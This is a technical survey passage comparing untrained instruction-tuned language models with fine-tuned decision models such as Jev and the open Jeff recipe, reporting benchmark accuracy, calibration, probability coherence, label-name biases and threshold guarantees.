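The case for using an untrained model depends heavily on the model. The table gives results from Geuter and colleagues, who used the same letter readout for every untrained model. The seven decision datasets contain 9,212 questions in total and cover tasks such as classifying questions and judging whether one statement follows from another.

| Model | Accuracy on seven decision datasets | OpenDecisions Capability | Accuracy on public JevBench |
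|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57.6% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.8% | 63.6 | 80.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.2% | – | – |
| Gemma 4 12B | 87.8% | 75.4 | 86.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.5% | – | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88.3% | 79.0 | 88.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.4% | 79.6 | 91.8% |
| Jev | 88.0% | 80.1 | 86.6% |

Accuracy on the seven datasets rises by 19 points between two and four billion parameters, then more slowly. Qwen3.5-4B is 6.5 points behind Jev on JevBench and 16.5 points behind on OpenDecisions. The gap is wider on OpenDecisions partly because it gives easy questions only a tenth of the weight in its accuracy score.

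Gemma 4 12B seems to match Jev on the seven datasets partly because the average gives a very small dataset the same weight as the others. That dataset has only 56 questions, of which Gemma 4 12B got 52 right and Jev 46. Without it, the averages would be 87.0% for Gemma 4 12B, 89.0% for Jev and 88.9% for Gemma 4 31B. The two largest models in the table would still match Jev, but Gemma 4 12B would be slightly behind.

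The model's family and version matter as well as its size. Gemma 4 12B did at least as well as Qwen3.5-27B, which has more than twice as many weights. Geuter and colleagues also tested two Qwen models that have 35 billion weights but use only three billion for each token. Both got about 87% on the seven datasets, close to the 27B models, with far less computation per token. They still need memory for all 35 billion weights.

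A developer who needs a very small model, perhaps to run it on a phone, cannot rely on the results for larger ones. Li and Wagle's readout of Qwen3-0.6B got 56.7% on the public JevBench questions, where guessing would get about a third right. It got 33.3% on the hard JevBench questions and 22.2% on Banking77.

### Untrained still means instruction-tuned

A *base model* has learned to continue text but has had no instruction tuning. Geuter and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions to find out how much instruction tuning contributes. They gave both versions the plain prompt that ends in "Answer:".

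| Model | Capability, base | Capability, instruction-tuned | JevBench accuracy, base | JevBench accuracy, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0 | 78.9 | 76.6% | 89.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.3 | 61.2 | 58.0% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.5 | 61.5 | 71.0% | 72.7% |

Instruction tuning added about 15 points of Capability to each Gemma model and four to the Qwen model. The base version of Gemma 4 31B can decide to some extent, but it scores far below Jev. After Geuter and colleagues fine-tuned it for decisions, it reached only 70.3, less than the instruction-tuned version scored without that fine-tuning.

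So a model can match Jev without further training only because its maker has already trained it extensively to follow instructions, possibly with many multiple-choice questions. This matters little in practice to a developer, who can download the instruction-tuned version as easily as the base version. But it weakens the claim that the base model already had the ability to decide, since much of that ability came from training on requests and replies.

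### Would a better readout help?

If the model lacked only a good readout, a better one should correct some of its remaining mistakes. Geuter and colleagues tested this by freezing the model and training a new output layer, which turns the model's final internal state into a score for each option. On Gemma 4 31B, the new layer scored 78.9 on OpenDecisions, no better than the 79.6 from the model's letter scores. On Qwen3.6-27B, none of the new layers beat the 88.3% that the letter scores achieved on the seven datasets. On Qwen3.5-4B, the new layers gained at most three points.

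For the larger models, the letter probabilities already capture about as much as a general-purpose output layer can extract. This suggests that a simple readout is enough to use the ability a model has. A better readout is also unlikely to fix many of the remaining mistakes, because most of them arise earlier in the model's computation.

Training may be better when software asks the same question over and over. When Zhang and colleagues fitted an output layer to labeled answers for one question, it was 13 points more accurate than their corrected readout at the same layer of the model. The model's internal state contained information about that question that the label probabilities did not reflect. But the gain did not carry over to new questions. When they fitted the output layer on 19 questions and tested it on a twentieth, repeating this for each of the 20, the best version got 58.0% right,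 compared with 62.8% for the plain label probabilities.

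## The case for training a decision model

If a better readout gains little, a developer who wants better decisions has to change the model itself. TypeSafe's argument for doing so starts with what chat models are trained to do. Companies finish training these models with *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn high rewards. The reward may depend on which replies people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) or on whether a program can confirm the answer (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, RLVR). Almeida, who worked on the research behind ChatGPT before founding TypeSafe, argues that existing language models tend to be overconfident and inconsistent even when a prompt asks for their confidence. TypeSafe trained Jev for a different goal, "answers with epistemically honest probabilities", and calls the method Reinforcement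 Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD).

The training objective affects whether the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose 60% of tickets of a certain kind belong to billing and 40% to account, and the model chooses billing with probability p. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. This is highest at p = 1, so training pushes the model toward certainty even though billing is wrong for 40% of these tickets. A squared penalty, like the one in the Brier score, has an expected value of 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², which is lowest at p = 0.6, the true frequency of billing.

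*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) found that RLVR makes models very overconfident. Geuter and colleagues found that, with the same plain prompt, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B was 15 points more confident than it was accurate, while the base version's confidence was within two points of its accuracy. But not every chat model has this problem, since for Qwen3.5-4B the base version was the overconfident one.

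### What outsiders can check about Jev

TypeSafe has not published Jev's reward, training data or architecture, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Jev's performance comes from the training objective. TypeSafe also publishes no results on public benchmarks. Tang and Zheng point out that the company's own evaluations compare Jev with the average answer of two frontier models. This measures Jev's agreement with those models, which may be wrong.

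Outside tests have found Jev well calibrated on some kinds of question. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) pools 279,925 answers to Choice questions from 22 datasets. On these, Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.028, compared with 0.063 for an open Qwen model and 0.208 for an open Gemma model. The average ECE over 33 datasets, which also include yes/no questions, was 0.074 for Jev and 0.075 for Qwen.

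The closest thing to an outside test of the objective is a third-party imitation of RLCD on Qwen3-0.6B. Tang and Zheng report that it raised the model's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights every category equally, by about eight points. In the same comparison, however, larger models without this training beat the original small model by more than that.

Jev also has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on how TypeSafe trained it, which is that it returns a probability for every option, rounded to two decimal places. Anthropic reports no token probabilities, as *JEV versus LLMs* notes, and services that run open models often limit them. A developer who rents models instead of running them may have no other easy way to get the full distribution.

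### An open recipe

Geuter and colleagues published a complete alternative, including the data and code. They trained their models, called Jeff (currently version 1.1), with ordinary supervised learning on questions paired with target answers, and used no reinforcement learning.

It starts from the letter readout. A language model's output layer has one row of weights per token. Multiplying a token's row by the model's final internal state, a long list of numbers *h*, gives that token's logit. The team copies the 16 rows for the letters A to P and adds a correction that training can adjust:

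```
z = W0·h + A·std(h) + b
```

Here W0 holds the 16 original rows, which stay fixed, and std(h) is the internal state rescaled to a standard range. For Gemma, the head also keeps the model's usual compression of the W0·h scores. Because A and b start at zero, this *decision head* gives exactly the same answers as the untrained model before the first training step, so training starts from a readout that already works.

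At the same time, the team trains LoRA matrices throughout the network. For each large weight matrix, LoRA trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. Their width is the *rank*, here 32. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, that means training 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

The training set, DecisionBank, has 261,561 questions from four sources:

| Source | Questions | Target |
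|---|---|---|
| Training data of decider, an earlier open decision model (79 public tasks and some custom questions) | 163,732 | Half dataset label, half teacher |
| Four public datasets with human votes | 9,168 | Half votes, half teacher |
| Questions written by language models | 60,219 | Teacher |
| Questions generated by code | 28,442 | Exact answer or exact probabilities |

The *teacher* is Qwen3.8-27B, which reasons in writing before it answers. The team averages two of the teacher's answers to get a probability for each option. Of the questions that language models wrote, the team kept only those where the model reached the intended answer again after reasoning. The trained model thus learns to give, in one step, answers that the teacher needed many tokens to work out.

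Most targets are *soft*, meaning that they spread the probability over several options. Suppose a dataset labels a ticket "billing" and the teacher gives billing 0.7 and account 0.3. The target is the average, 0.85 for billing and 0.15 for account. Training then minimizes the *cross-entropy* between the target t and the model's probabilities p:

```
loss = − sum over all k of t_k × log(p_k)
```

The loss for this ticket is lowest, at 0.42, when the model gives billing a probability of 0.85. If the model gives billing 0.99, the loss rises to 0.70, about the same as for an even split (0.69). Overconfidence therefore raises the loss even when the top answer is right.

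The software shuffles the options in every pass through the data so that the model cannot learn to favor a position, but it keeps the levels of a scale in order. A run takes 1,500 steps of 65,536 tokens, about 98 million tokens including padding. The team trains each model three times with different random seeds and averages the three sets of weights (a *model soup*). It then fits a temperature of at least 1 for each question type, so this step can reduce confidence but not increase it. For the trained Gemma 4 31B, the temperatures are 1.49 for choices, 1.57 for yes/no questions and 1.11 for scales.

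### The gains on OpenDecisions

All four models improved by more than the margin of error:

| Model | Capability, untrained | Capability, trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.6 | 89.0 | 9.4 ± 2.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0 | 86.8 | 7.8 ± 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 75.4 | 85.0 | 9.6 ± 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.6 | 79.3 | 15.7 ± 2.9 |

Training raised the three larger models well above Jev's score of 80.1 and brought the smallest level with it. More of the gain came from accuracy than from calibration. For Gemma 4 31B, the accuracy half of the score rose from 71.9 to 83.5 and the calibration half from 87.4 to 94.5.

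The result for Qwen3.5-4B may matter most to developers, because the trained model does about as well on OpenDecisions as the untrained Gemma 4 31B, which has nearly eight times as many weights and needs far more memory. But on the public JevBench questions, the trained Qwen model got 85.7% right, while the untrained Gemma model got 91.8%.

Some of the largest gains came on questions generated by the same code as part of the training set, but with different random values. Gemma 4 31B improved from 53.4 to 76.1 on counting traps and from 79.3 to 96.7 on composite policy rules (both corrected for guessing). The team therefore trained it again without the 28,442 training questions from that code. Its Capability was 1.8 points lower than with them, but still improved by more than seven points. It also improved a lot on question families written by language models, for example from 55.5 to 74.5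 on pairs of questions that differ in one detail.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

To find out where the gain comes from, the team removed or changed one part at a time. These experiments used Gemma 4 31B and the earlier Jeff 1.0 recipe, which had different data and only 400 training steps. The margins are two to three points, and the team ran most variants only once.

| Variant | Capability |
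|---|---|
| Jeff 1.0 recipe (mean of three runs) | 84.4 |
| No training | 79.6 |
| Decision head only, rest of the model frozen | 78.9 |
| LoRA only, original letter rows unchanged | 84.9 |
| Decision head trained first, then LoRA and head together | 82.5 |
| Base model instead of the instruction-tuned one | 70.3 |
| Public data only, without teacher labels | 82.5 |
| One right answer per question instead of soft targets | 84.1 |

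Training only the head brings no improvement, while LoRA with the original letter rows brings all of it. Training therefore helps by changing the internal state that the letter scores are computed from. This fits poorly with the view of Zhang and colleagues that only the readout needs correcting. Their corrections may still help with biases toward certain labels or positions, but on OpenDecisions the larger gain came from changing the model.

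Tang and Zheng reach a similar conclusion from two earlier experiments. Yu and Yao found that a dedicated decision head was no more accurate than the ordinary letter scores when the base model, data and training budget were the same. A head trained on at most four options also did much worse on eight. Ren and colleagues compared a purpose-built decision readout with the label probabilities of a model fine-tuned to write its answers. The purpose-built readout separated the two classes slightly better (0.972 against 0.950, where 1 is perfect), and the calibration error was the same.

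The base model still scores low after a few hundred steps of training on decisions, so that training cannot replace the much broader training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

Several details seem to matter little. LoRA ranks from 16 to 128 all gave scores between 84.4 and 84.9, so a developer could probably train a smaller adapter. Soft targets had no measurable advantage over single right answers. Dropping the questions with teacher labels lowered the score by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. Data and training length appear to matter more. Version 1.0 raised Qwen3.5-4B only from 63.6 to 66.7 and left Gemma 4 12B slightly below its untrained score (74.5 against 75.4). Version 1.1 raised the same two models to 79.3 and 85.0. The team changed the data, the number of steps and several other things at once, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. But a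 developer who trains a model with a reasonable first recipe could easily see no improvement.

### Does training need a special objective?

Geuter and colleagues also tried an objective that they consider their closest equivalent to RLCD. They gave the decision head an extra output, "abstain". A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs *r*, and abstaining earns 0. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − r(1 − p) from answering, so it should answer only when

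```
p ≥ r / (1 + r)
```

With r = 3, the threshold is 0.75. If a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right, answering loses 0.2 on average, so abstaining is better. The objective rewards a model for detecting its own uncertainty, which is close to what TypeSafe says it wants. Because the right answers are known, the team can calculate the expected reward exactly and doesn't need the trial and error of reinforcement learning.

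With LoRA on Gemma 4 31B, a mix of this objective and cross-entropy scored 83.7 with r = 1 and 84.8 with r = 3. The objective alone scored 81.2. Three runs with cross-entropy alone scored between 83.8 and 85.3, so beating Jev on OpenDecisions doesn't require a special objective. TypeSafe's actual reward may work better than this imitation, and Geuter and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning or a new architecture could improve on their results.

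### Where trained and untrained systems stand

On the official JevBench leaderboard (version 1.8.10, November 2026), the top open systems are well ahead of Jev. The scores below are for Capability, which leaves out speed and cost.

| System | Capability on JevBench |
|---|---|
| Torchcast-decision-31B | 89.5 |
| MetaDecision-31B-rain | 88.3 |
| Karpo-decision-31B | 87.2 |
| Jeff-1.1-Large (Gemma 4 31B) | 85.9 |
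| Mammoth-1 | 85.2 |
| Jeff-1.1-Medium (Gemma 4 12B) | 81.9 |
| Torchcast Decision 4B | 77.5 |
| Jeff-1.1-Qwen-4B | 77.3 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 77.1 |

None of the systems that Geuter and colleagues identify as untrained readouts is among the leaders. But each system answers its own sample of questions, so small differences mean little. Jeff-1.1-Large has been evaluated for the leaderboard but not yet officially ranked. The Jeff entries also reason in writing on a small share of questions, which adds one or two points on OpenDecisions.

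A scoring rule may also widen the gap between Jeff and Jev. JevBench counts a yes/no answer as wrong if its probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The Jeff software moves every such probability to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer, so the rule never applies to Jeff's answers. On OpenDecisions, scoring by this rule lowers Jev from 80.1 to 73.8 and leaves Jeff-1.1-Large unchanged. Because the adjustment turns a probability of 0.55 into 0.801, a developer who wants to send doubtful yes/no cases to a person would need to switch it off.

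Untrained systems do better when speed and price count. *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* (2026), a Korean overview from early October, ranks the untrained readout Cygnet first on the overall JevBench Score at 73.7, ahead of the fine-tuned Winnow-12B (73.2) and Jev (72.1). It also reports a Hugging Face engineer's index of 70 models on 38 benchmarks. Jev led that index with 57.9, but Gemma 4 31B scored 57.3 with only its decoding changed.

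Fine-tuning does not guarantee a good score either. Six teams have released fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which range from 71.3 to 88.5 in Capability on OpenDecisions. Two of them, Open-Jev-27B and Cloudflare's Clef, score below the older Qwen3.6-27B, which was not fine-tuned. The highest, StartLux-27B Instant, is level with Jeff-1.1-Large. The study's best system without fine-tuning, deck31b, uses Gemma 4 31B and scores 81.3.

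Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ranks commercial decision models on an index that gives private datasets 45% of the weight. In its 8 November release, Nace AI's Drex Max v1.1 and Fastino Labs' GLiDE v1.2 both scored 73, and Baseten's Mammoth 27B scored 72. Two language models that reason before answering scored 76 and 77, but the cheaper of them cost 15 times as much per task as Drex Max and took about 40 times as long. These results support the claim that decision models are cheap for their quality. They provide little evidence about the effect of training, because the index doesn't compare trained models with untrained versions of the same model.

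One of the index's tests shows why a few points of accuracy can justify training. The test has 15 questions about each document, and a document counts as correct only if all 15 answers are right. Drex Max gets 97% of individual answers right but only 63% of documents, as expected if its errors were independent (0.97¹⁵ = 0.63). Errors compound in the same way in software that chains many decisions together.

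### Using a model that someone else has trained

A developer can now download a general decision model and avoid the labeled data, computing time and expertise that training one requires. Geuter and colleagues have released their four models. Ollama (2026), which makes software for running models on one's own computer, added three decision models in September, including the 9B model Nimble. In a Pac-Man demonstration on a MacBook Pro, Nimble averaged 91 milliseconds per decision. Large companies also sell such models. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) describes Microsoft-Decision-1, which Microsoft offers for routing, classification and similar tasks.

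Many developers therefore choose between two finished models. The trained one may cost no more to run than the untrained one, although someone has to train each new base model first.

### Limits of the evidence

Geuter and colleagues chose some of their settings, including the length of training, by looking at scores on OpenDecisions, which favors their own models on that test to an unknown degree. They did not use JevBench or the other public benchmarks this way. Their teacher model, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the three models that checked many of the OpenDecisions answers, so a model trained to imitate it may repeat its mistakes and have them marked correct. On seven public decision datasets, the trained Gemma 4 31B was no more accurate than the untrained one (88.2% against 88.4%).

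The comparison with Jev is also slightly out of date. Geuter and colleagues tested version 1.13.0. In a later post, *Jev*, TypeSafe AI announced version 1.14.0, which it describes as improved.

Even the older Jev keeps most of its lead in general knowledge. Training raised Gemma 4 31B's average on the six standard exams and question sets only from 88.2% to 89.5%, even though DecisionBank includes training questions from four of them. Jev averaged 92.9%. If a developer's decisions depend on facts that the state doesn't supply, a model with more general knowledge will probably help more than this kind of fine-tuning.

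## The case for trusting neither until its probabilities are tested

The arguments for untrained and trained models rest mainly on accuracy and calibration. Researchers who audited decision models in autumn 2026 think developers should check more than these, because any softmax over a list returns numbers that add up to one, even if the model has misread the question. Jev's documentation states that the model never makes a *type error*, meaning it always picks one of the listed options. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) points out that the software guarantees this by how it constructs the output, so it is no evidence of good decisions. The same is true when a developer reads an untrained model's probabilities over numbered options.

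### What the number is a probability of

Suppose the state of a payout ticket includes company notes showing that 70 of the last 100 failed payouts came from billing errors and 30 from technical faults. Company policy is to send every failed payout to billing first, and nine in ten support agents follow it. If the question is which team should get the ticket, the probability that "billing" is the right answer is close to 1, because the policy settles it. The share of support agents who would choose billing is 0.90, and the share of past failures caused by billing errors is 0.70.

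All three are reasonable probabilities for "billing", but a readout returns only one number. A developer needs the first to know whether the ticket will reach the right team, the second to predict what the staff will do, and the third to estimate the cost of billing errors.

*What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that researchers often confuse the different quantities a model's probabilities can represent. Take a coin that lands on heads 60% of the time. A model rewarded for correct predictions should give "heads" a probability close to 1. A model asked how often the coin lands on heads should answer 0.60. A model that continues a text about a coin should give "heads" a probability that matches how often people write it, which may be more often than coins land that way. Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers should not read the probability of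 generating an answer as the model's confidence in it.

They also object to treating the share of people who give an answer as the chance that it is right. If 101 people judge a question independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority answer is right about 98% of the time, although only about 60% of them give it. In other cases the majority is wrong.

Training for decisions doesn't remove the ambiguity. Jeff's training set, DecisionBank, mixes dataset labels, human votes and exact probabilities, so the trained model has to infer from each question which kind of number to return.

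A good reply to this argument is that it concerns what training aims at, not how far off any particular model is. If a developer checks a few hundred answers and finds the model calibrated, the probability it gives an answer can be read as the chance that the answer is right for similar questions, whatever the training was meant to produce. But this check doesn't show that the same probability is a good estimate of how people would vote or how often an event happens.

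### Marbles in a bag

When a text states the relevant numbers, anyone can calculate the right probability and compare it with the model's. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) did this with 12 language models in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*. In one example, a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and someone draws one without looking. The model should give "red" a probability of 99/197, or 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

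The team generated 165,000 marble problems by varying the colors, their order and the numbers. Another 33,600 problems used short stories, such as one about lightning striking a tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. On the marble problems, GPT-4o's probabilities were off by about 28 percentage points on average. A fixed rule that gives 70% to whichever color has more marbles would be off by about 11 points. This rule beat all 12 models on both kinds of problem.

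Wagner and Abend's argument might partly justify the 99.7%, since anyone who has to predict the marble should say red. But Lovering and colleagues had told the instruction-tuned models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text. Some errors were also unrelated to the numbers. When the prompt listed purple marbles first and white ones second, GPT-4o-mini favored purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, although white was more common in about half of them.

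Instruction tuning made models much more likely to name one of the two colors, raising the answer mass of Gemma 2 27B from 54% to 100%. But it also concentrated the probability on one color. The *entropy* of the tuned models' answers, a measure of how widely they spread the probability, averaged only 47% of the correct value on the marble problems.

These models are now old, but *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney and Wails, 2025) found a similar problem in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat. On ten prompts about events such as rolling a die, both models always named a possible outcome, but their token probabilities differed from the theoretical ones. Both studies predate Jev and cover only general language models. A decision model might do better if its training data includes questions with exact probabilities, as DecisionBank does.

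### Probabilities that contradict each other

Some faults show up even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a program asks a model "Is billing the right team?" and gets a probability of 0.70 for "yes". It then asks "Is billing not the right team?" and gets 0.60 for "yes". Exactly one of the two questions has "yes" as its correct answer, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.30. If the program acts on every "yes" above 0.5, it will send the ticket to billing if it asks the first question and to another team if it asks the second.

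The statistician Bruno de Finetti described the cost of such contradictions in terms of bets. Suppose the program treats each probability as a fair price for a bet that pays $1:

```
bet that billing is right:       pays $0.70
bet that billing is not right:   pays $0.60
total paid:                      $1.30
total won, whatever happens:     $1.00
certain loss:                    $0.30
```

Probabilities are *coherent* if no set of bets priced at them guarantees a loss. A developer could force the two answers to agree by averaging 0.70 with 1 − 0.60, which gives 0.55, but 0.55 may still be wrong.

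As Tang and Zheng note, the interface of a decision model does not prevent incoherence, because the model answers each question without seeing its other answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured how often incoherence occurs. They used 100 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, and 60 medical research questions from PubMedQA. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label X, they asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two. In a tenth question, they listed all three labels and asked which one applied.

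They put these questions to Jev and to an untrained Qwen3.8-27B. They read Qwen's probabilities both from the first token of its answer and from the probabilities it wrote out as text.

| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of P(X) + P(not X) from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| "Yes" to both X and not X (of 480 pairs) | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both X and not X (of 480 pairs) | 1 | 196 | 10 |
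| Average sum of P(X) over the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Jev was the most coherent on statements and their negations, but it made systematic errors. It tended to overestimate the probability of any single label, so its three probabilities added up to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Jev's answers vary slightly between repeated requests, but this variation would explain a distance of only 0.013.

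Qwen's first-token readout had the opposite fault and rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs. Jev's contradictions were mostly on low-confidence items, and its average distance fell to 0.018 on its most confident answers. Qwen's first-token distance was 0.272 even on its most confident answers, so a high probability did not indicate that its answers were consistent.

The audit can't show that Jev's training caused its lead, because Li and colleagues tested only one untrained model, with its reasoning turned off. The choice of readout also mattered a great deal, since using written probabilities cut Qwen's distance by more than half. Someone who favors untrained models could fairly blame the readout for much of the untrained model's weaker result.

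A developer can also avoid many contradictions by putting all the options in one list, as the numbered readout does, so that their probabilities add up to 1. But Li and colleagues found that a label's probability in the list differed from its probability in a separate yes/no question by 0.09 on average for Jev and by 0.13 for Qwen's first-token readout. A threshold chosen for one kind of question may therefore be wrong for the other, and TypeSafe advises against using the same threshold for both.

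A model could pass these tests without being useful. For example, a model that gave every label a probability of 1/3, whatever the text, would be perfectly coherent. The audit is also small and used only one wording for each kind of question, so some of the contradictions may come from a general sensitivity to wording.

### Option names that override their definitions

Decision models let a developer give each option a short name and a definition, for example "billing", defined as "invoices, payments and refunds". Developers use the definition to state rules the model could not guess, such as "escalate if the customer is on the Enterprise plan and asks for a refund". *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* reports that Jev and two open decision models tend to follow the name rather than the definition.

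*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* investigates why, using open models. One experiment uses PolicyBench, a set of invented support tickets where only the options' definitions contain the rule. The options are named either meaningfully ("escalate" and "hold") or with the letters A and B. Another experiment uses three public classification tasks and puts each definition under another option's name. The definitions remain correct, so a model that follows them should do as well as before the swap. In the table, Laya and VON are small open decision models, and the others are language models with no training for decisions.

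| Model | PolicyBench, meaningful names | PolicyBench, letters | Public tasks, correct names | Public tasks, swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya typed-decisions | 74.2% | 89.3% | 84.9% | 13.6% |
| VON | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 90.9% | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 72.3% | 87.7% | 83.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 51.4% | 77.6% | 45.2% |

Laya, Qwen and Mistral applied the rules better when the options were named with letters instead of meaningful names. On the public tasks, deleting every definition made no measurable difference to Laya's accuracy (85.6% without definitions, 84.9% with them). Swapping the names is an artificial test, since a reader could call such a request ambiguous. The comparison between meaningful names and letters is more convincing because neither version contains a contradiction.

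VON is unaffected because its software gives the model only the definition, whereas Laya's software puts the name before the definition. The researchers changed this one line of code in both systems without changing the weights. Laya then gave the same answers whatever the names were, while VON began to show the fault, and its accuracy with swapped names fell from 85.1% to 22.8%. This is strong evidence that the way the software writes the options causes the problem. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* had attributed the problem to the decision head, but Qwen and Mistral behave similarly without one.

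Trained and untrained models therefore share this fault, and the remedy works for both. It is especially easy to apply with a numbered readout, because the developer can write `[1] invoices, payments and refunds` and leave out the name. But leaving out informative names can reduce accuracy. Laya's accuracy on the public tasks dropped from 84.9% to 80.7% without them. Letters can also cause problems. With the options named A and B, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to 98.6% of the PolicyBench tickets.

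A developer can check whether names affect a model's probabilities by asking the same question twice with different names and comparing the results. The test doesn't require knowing the right answers, and it works on closed models too. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* cites a count by Tang and Zheng, who found such a test in only one of the 27 early papers where it would have applied. Only five of 26 compared a decision model with the label probabilities of an ordinary language model.

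The same study also tested reversed questions by adding "Is it false that" to the start of yes/no questions. This reverses the correct answer, but the three Laya models and VON gave the same answer as before on 97% to 98% of questions. The accuracy of Laya typed-decisions fell from 64.2% to 35.8%, and telling it to watch for the reversal didn't help. The untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B was somewhat better but still repeated its answer 80% of the time.

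Here the small trained models did worse than an untrained one, but in the coherence audit Jev handled negation much better than Qwen3.8-27B. Results for one decision model may therefore not hold for another. In either case, it is safest to phrase questions positively.

Confidence scores aren't a reliable way to catch these mistakes. If we pick one right and one wrong answer from Laya typed-decisions at random, the right one has the higher confidence 81% of the time with the original names, but only 24% of the time with swapped names. In the swapped case, a program that accepted confident answers and sent the rest to a person would tend to accept the wrong ones.

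### What a threshold can promise

Many developers want to make a promise such as "at least 95% of the tickets we route automatically will reach the right team". The obvious method is to collect some tickets with known answers and find the lowest threshold above which 95% of the decisions are right. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) tested this method on Jev and five versions of Laya, mostly with voice-assistant requests that the models had to match to one of five intents.

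Brom drew thousands of samples from each set of questions, chose a threshold on each sample, and checked the accuracy above that threshold on the whole set. A method passed if accuracy fell below the target in no more than 5% of the samples. The obvious method failed 147 of 190 such evaluations. On average, accuracy fell below the target in 29% of the samples for Jev and 48% for Laya as released.

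The method picks a threshold where the accuracy in the sample has just reached 95%, so the true accuracy is about as likely to be below 95% as above it. *Learn then Test* is safer because it starts from the highest threshold and lowers it only while the sample gives strong evidence that the accuracy is high enough. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time would get 59 answers in a row right with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Supporting a claim of 95% accuracy therefore takes at least 59 answers, even if the model gets them all right, and a claim of 99% takes at least 299.

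The Learn then Test guarantee held in all 190 evaluations, but the method sent more cases to a person. With Jev, the software decided an average of 478 cases per 1,000 by itself, compared with 659 under the obvious method.

A carefully set threshold can fail on different texts. Brom set one for Jev on English requests and applied it to similar requests in 51 other languages. Jev's calibration error stayed at or below 0.03 in every language, but its accuracy on accepted requests met the promised 95% in only eight. In English, that accuracy had been 96.2%, so any drop of more than 1.2 points broke the promise. Ordinary typing errors often broke it too. In two of six cases, Learn then Test failed even on new requests from the same collection in the same language.

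Even a very high probability does not guarantee a correct answer. Jev gave a probability of 1.00 on 728 Portuguese requests and got four of them wrong. This is consistent with good calibration, since Jev rounds to two decimals and 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 up. For one fine-tuned version of Laya, Brom searched for the most damaging typing error in each of 200 Portuguese requests. A single error changed 27.5% of the decisions, many of which had started with a probability above 0.99.

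The audit includes no untrained language model. But choosing a threshold that only just passes on a sample is risky with any model, and so is applying it to texts unlike those in the sample. These results give no reason to prefer an untrained model to a trained one.

Supporters of either can reply that probabilities are useful for sorting even when they come with no guarantee. A person checking the 10% of Portuguese requests on which Jev was least confident would have caught 32 of its 53 errors. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to choose which cases a person should review.

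A developer who wants to promise a particular accuracy needs to check decisions against known answers, whichever model makes them. This weakens a major argument for using a model without training, that it needs no labeled data. Once a developer has collected labels, trying fine-tuning may take few more. Brom found that 250 labels were enough for a fine-tuned Laya to become more accurate than Jev on financial tweets, but on news headlines it took 8,000 to come within two points of Jev. The developer would still need separate examples for training and for choosing the threshold.

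## Are the untrained model's probabilities calibrated?

Some untrained models are close to calibrated and others are badly overconfident. Published expected calibration error (ECE) for untrained models ranges from 0.014 to 0.395, so a probability threshold of 0.9 can be safe with one model and nearly useless with another. Differences between models account for much of this range, but the questions, the prompt and chance also contribute.

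### What earlier work found

The view that these probabilities are calibrated goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion weights on lettered options. The largest models were well calibrated on MMLU and on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. The model had to see the options before answering, because otherwise the probability of a right answer such as "Washington" is split among different ways of writing the same name.

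These were base models, which developers rarely use for decisions. Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested a version trained with human feedback, and its probabilities were far from calibrated. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three test sets.

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) later tested 14 chat models on five question sets and found the same overconfidence in most of them. The more accurate models were not measurably better calibrated.

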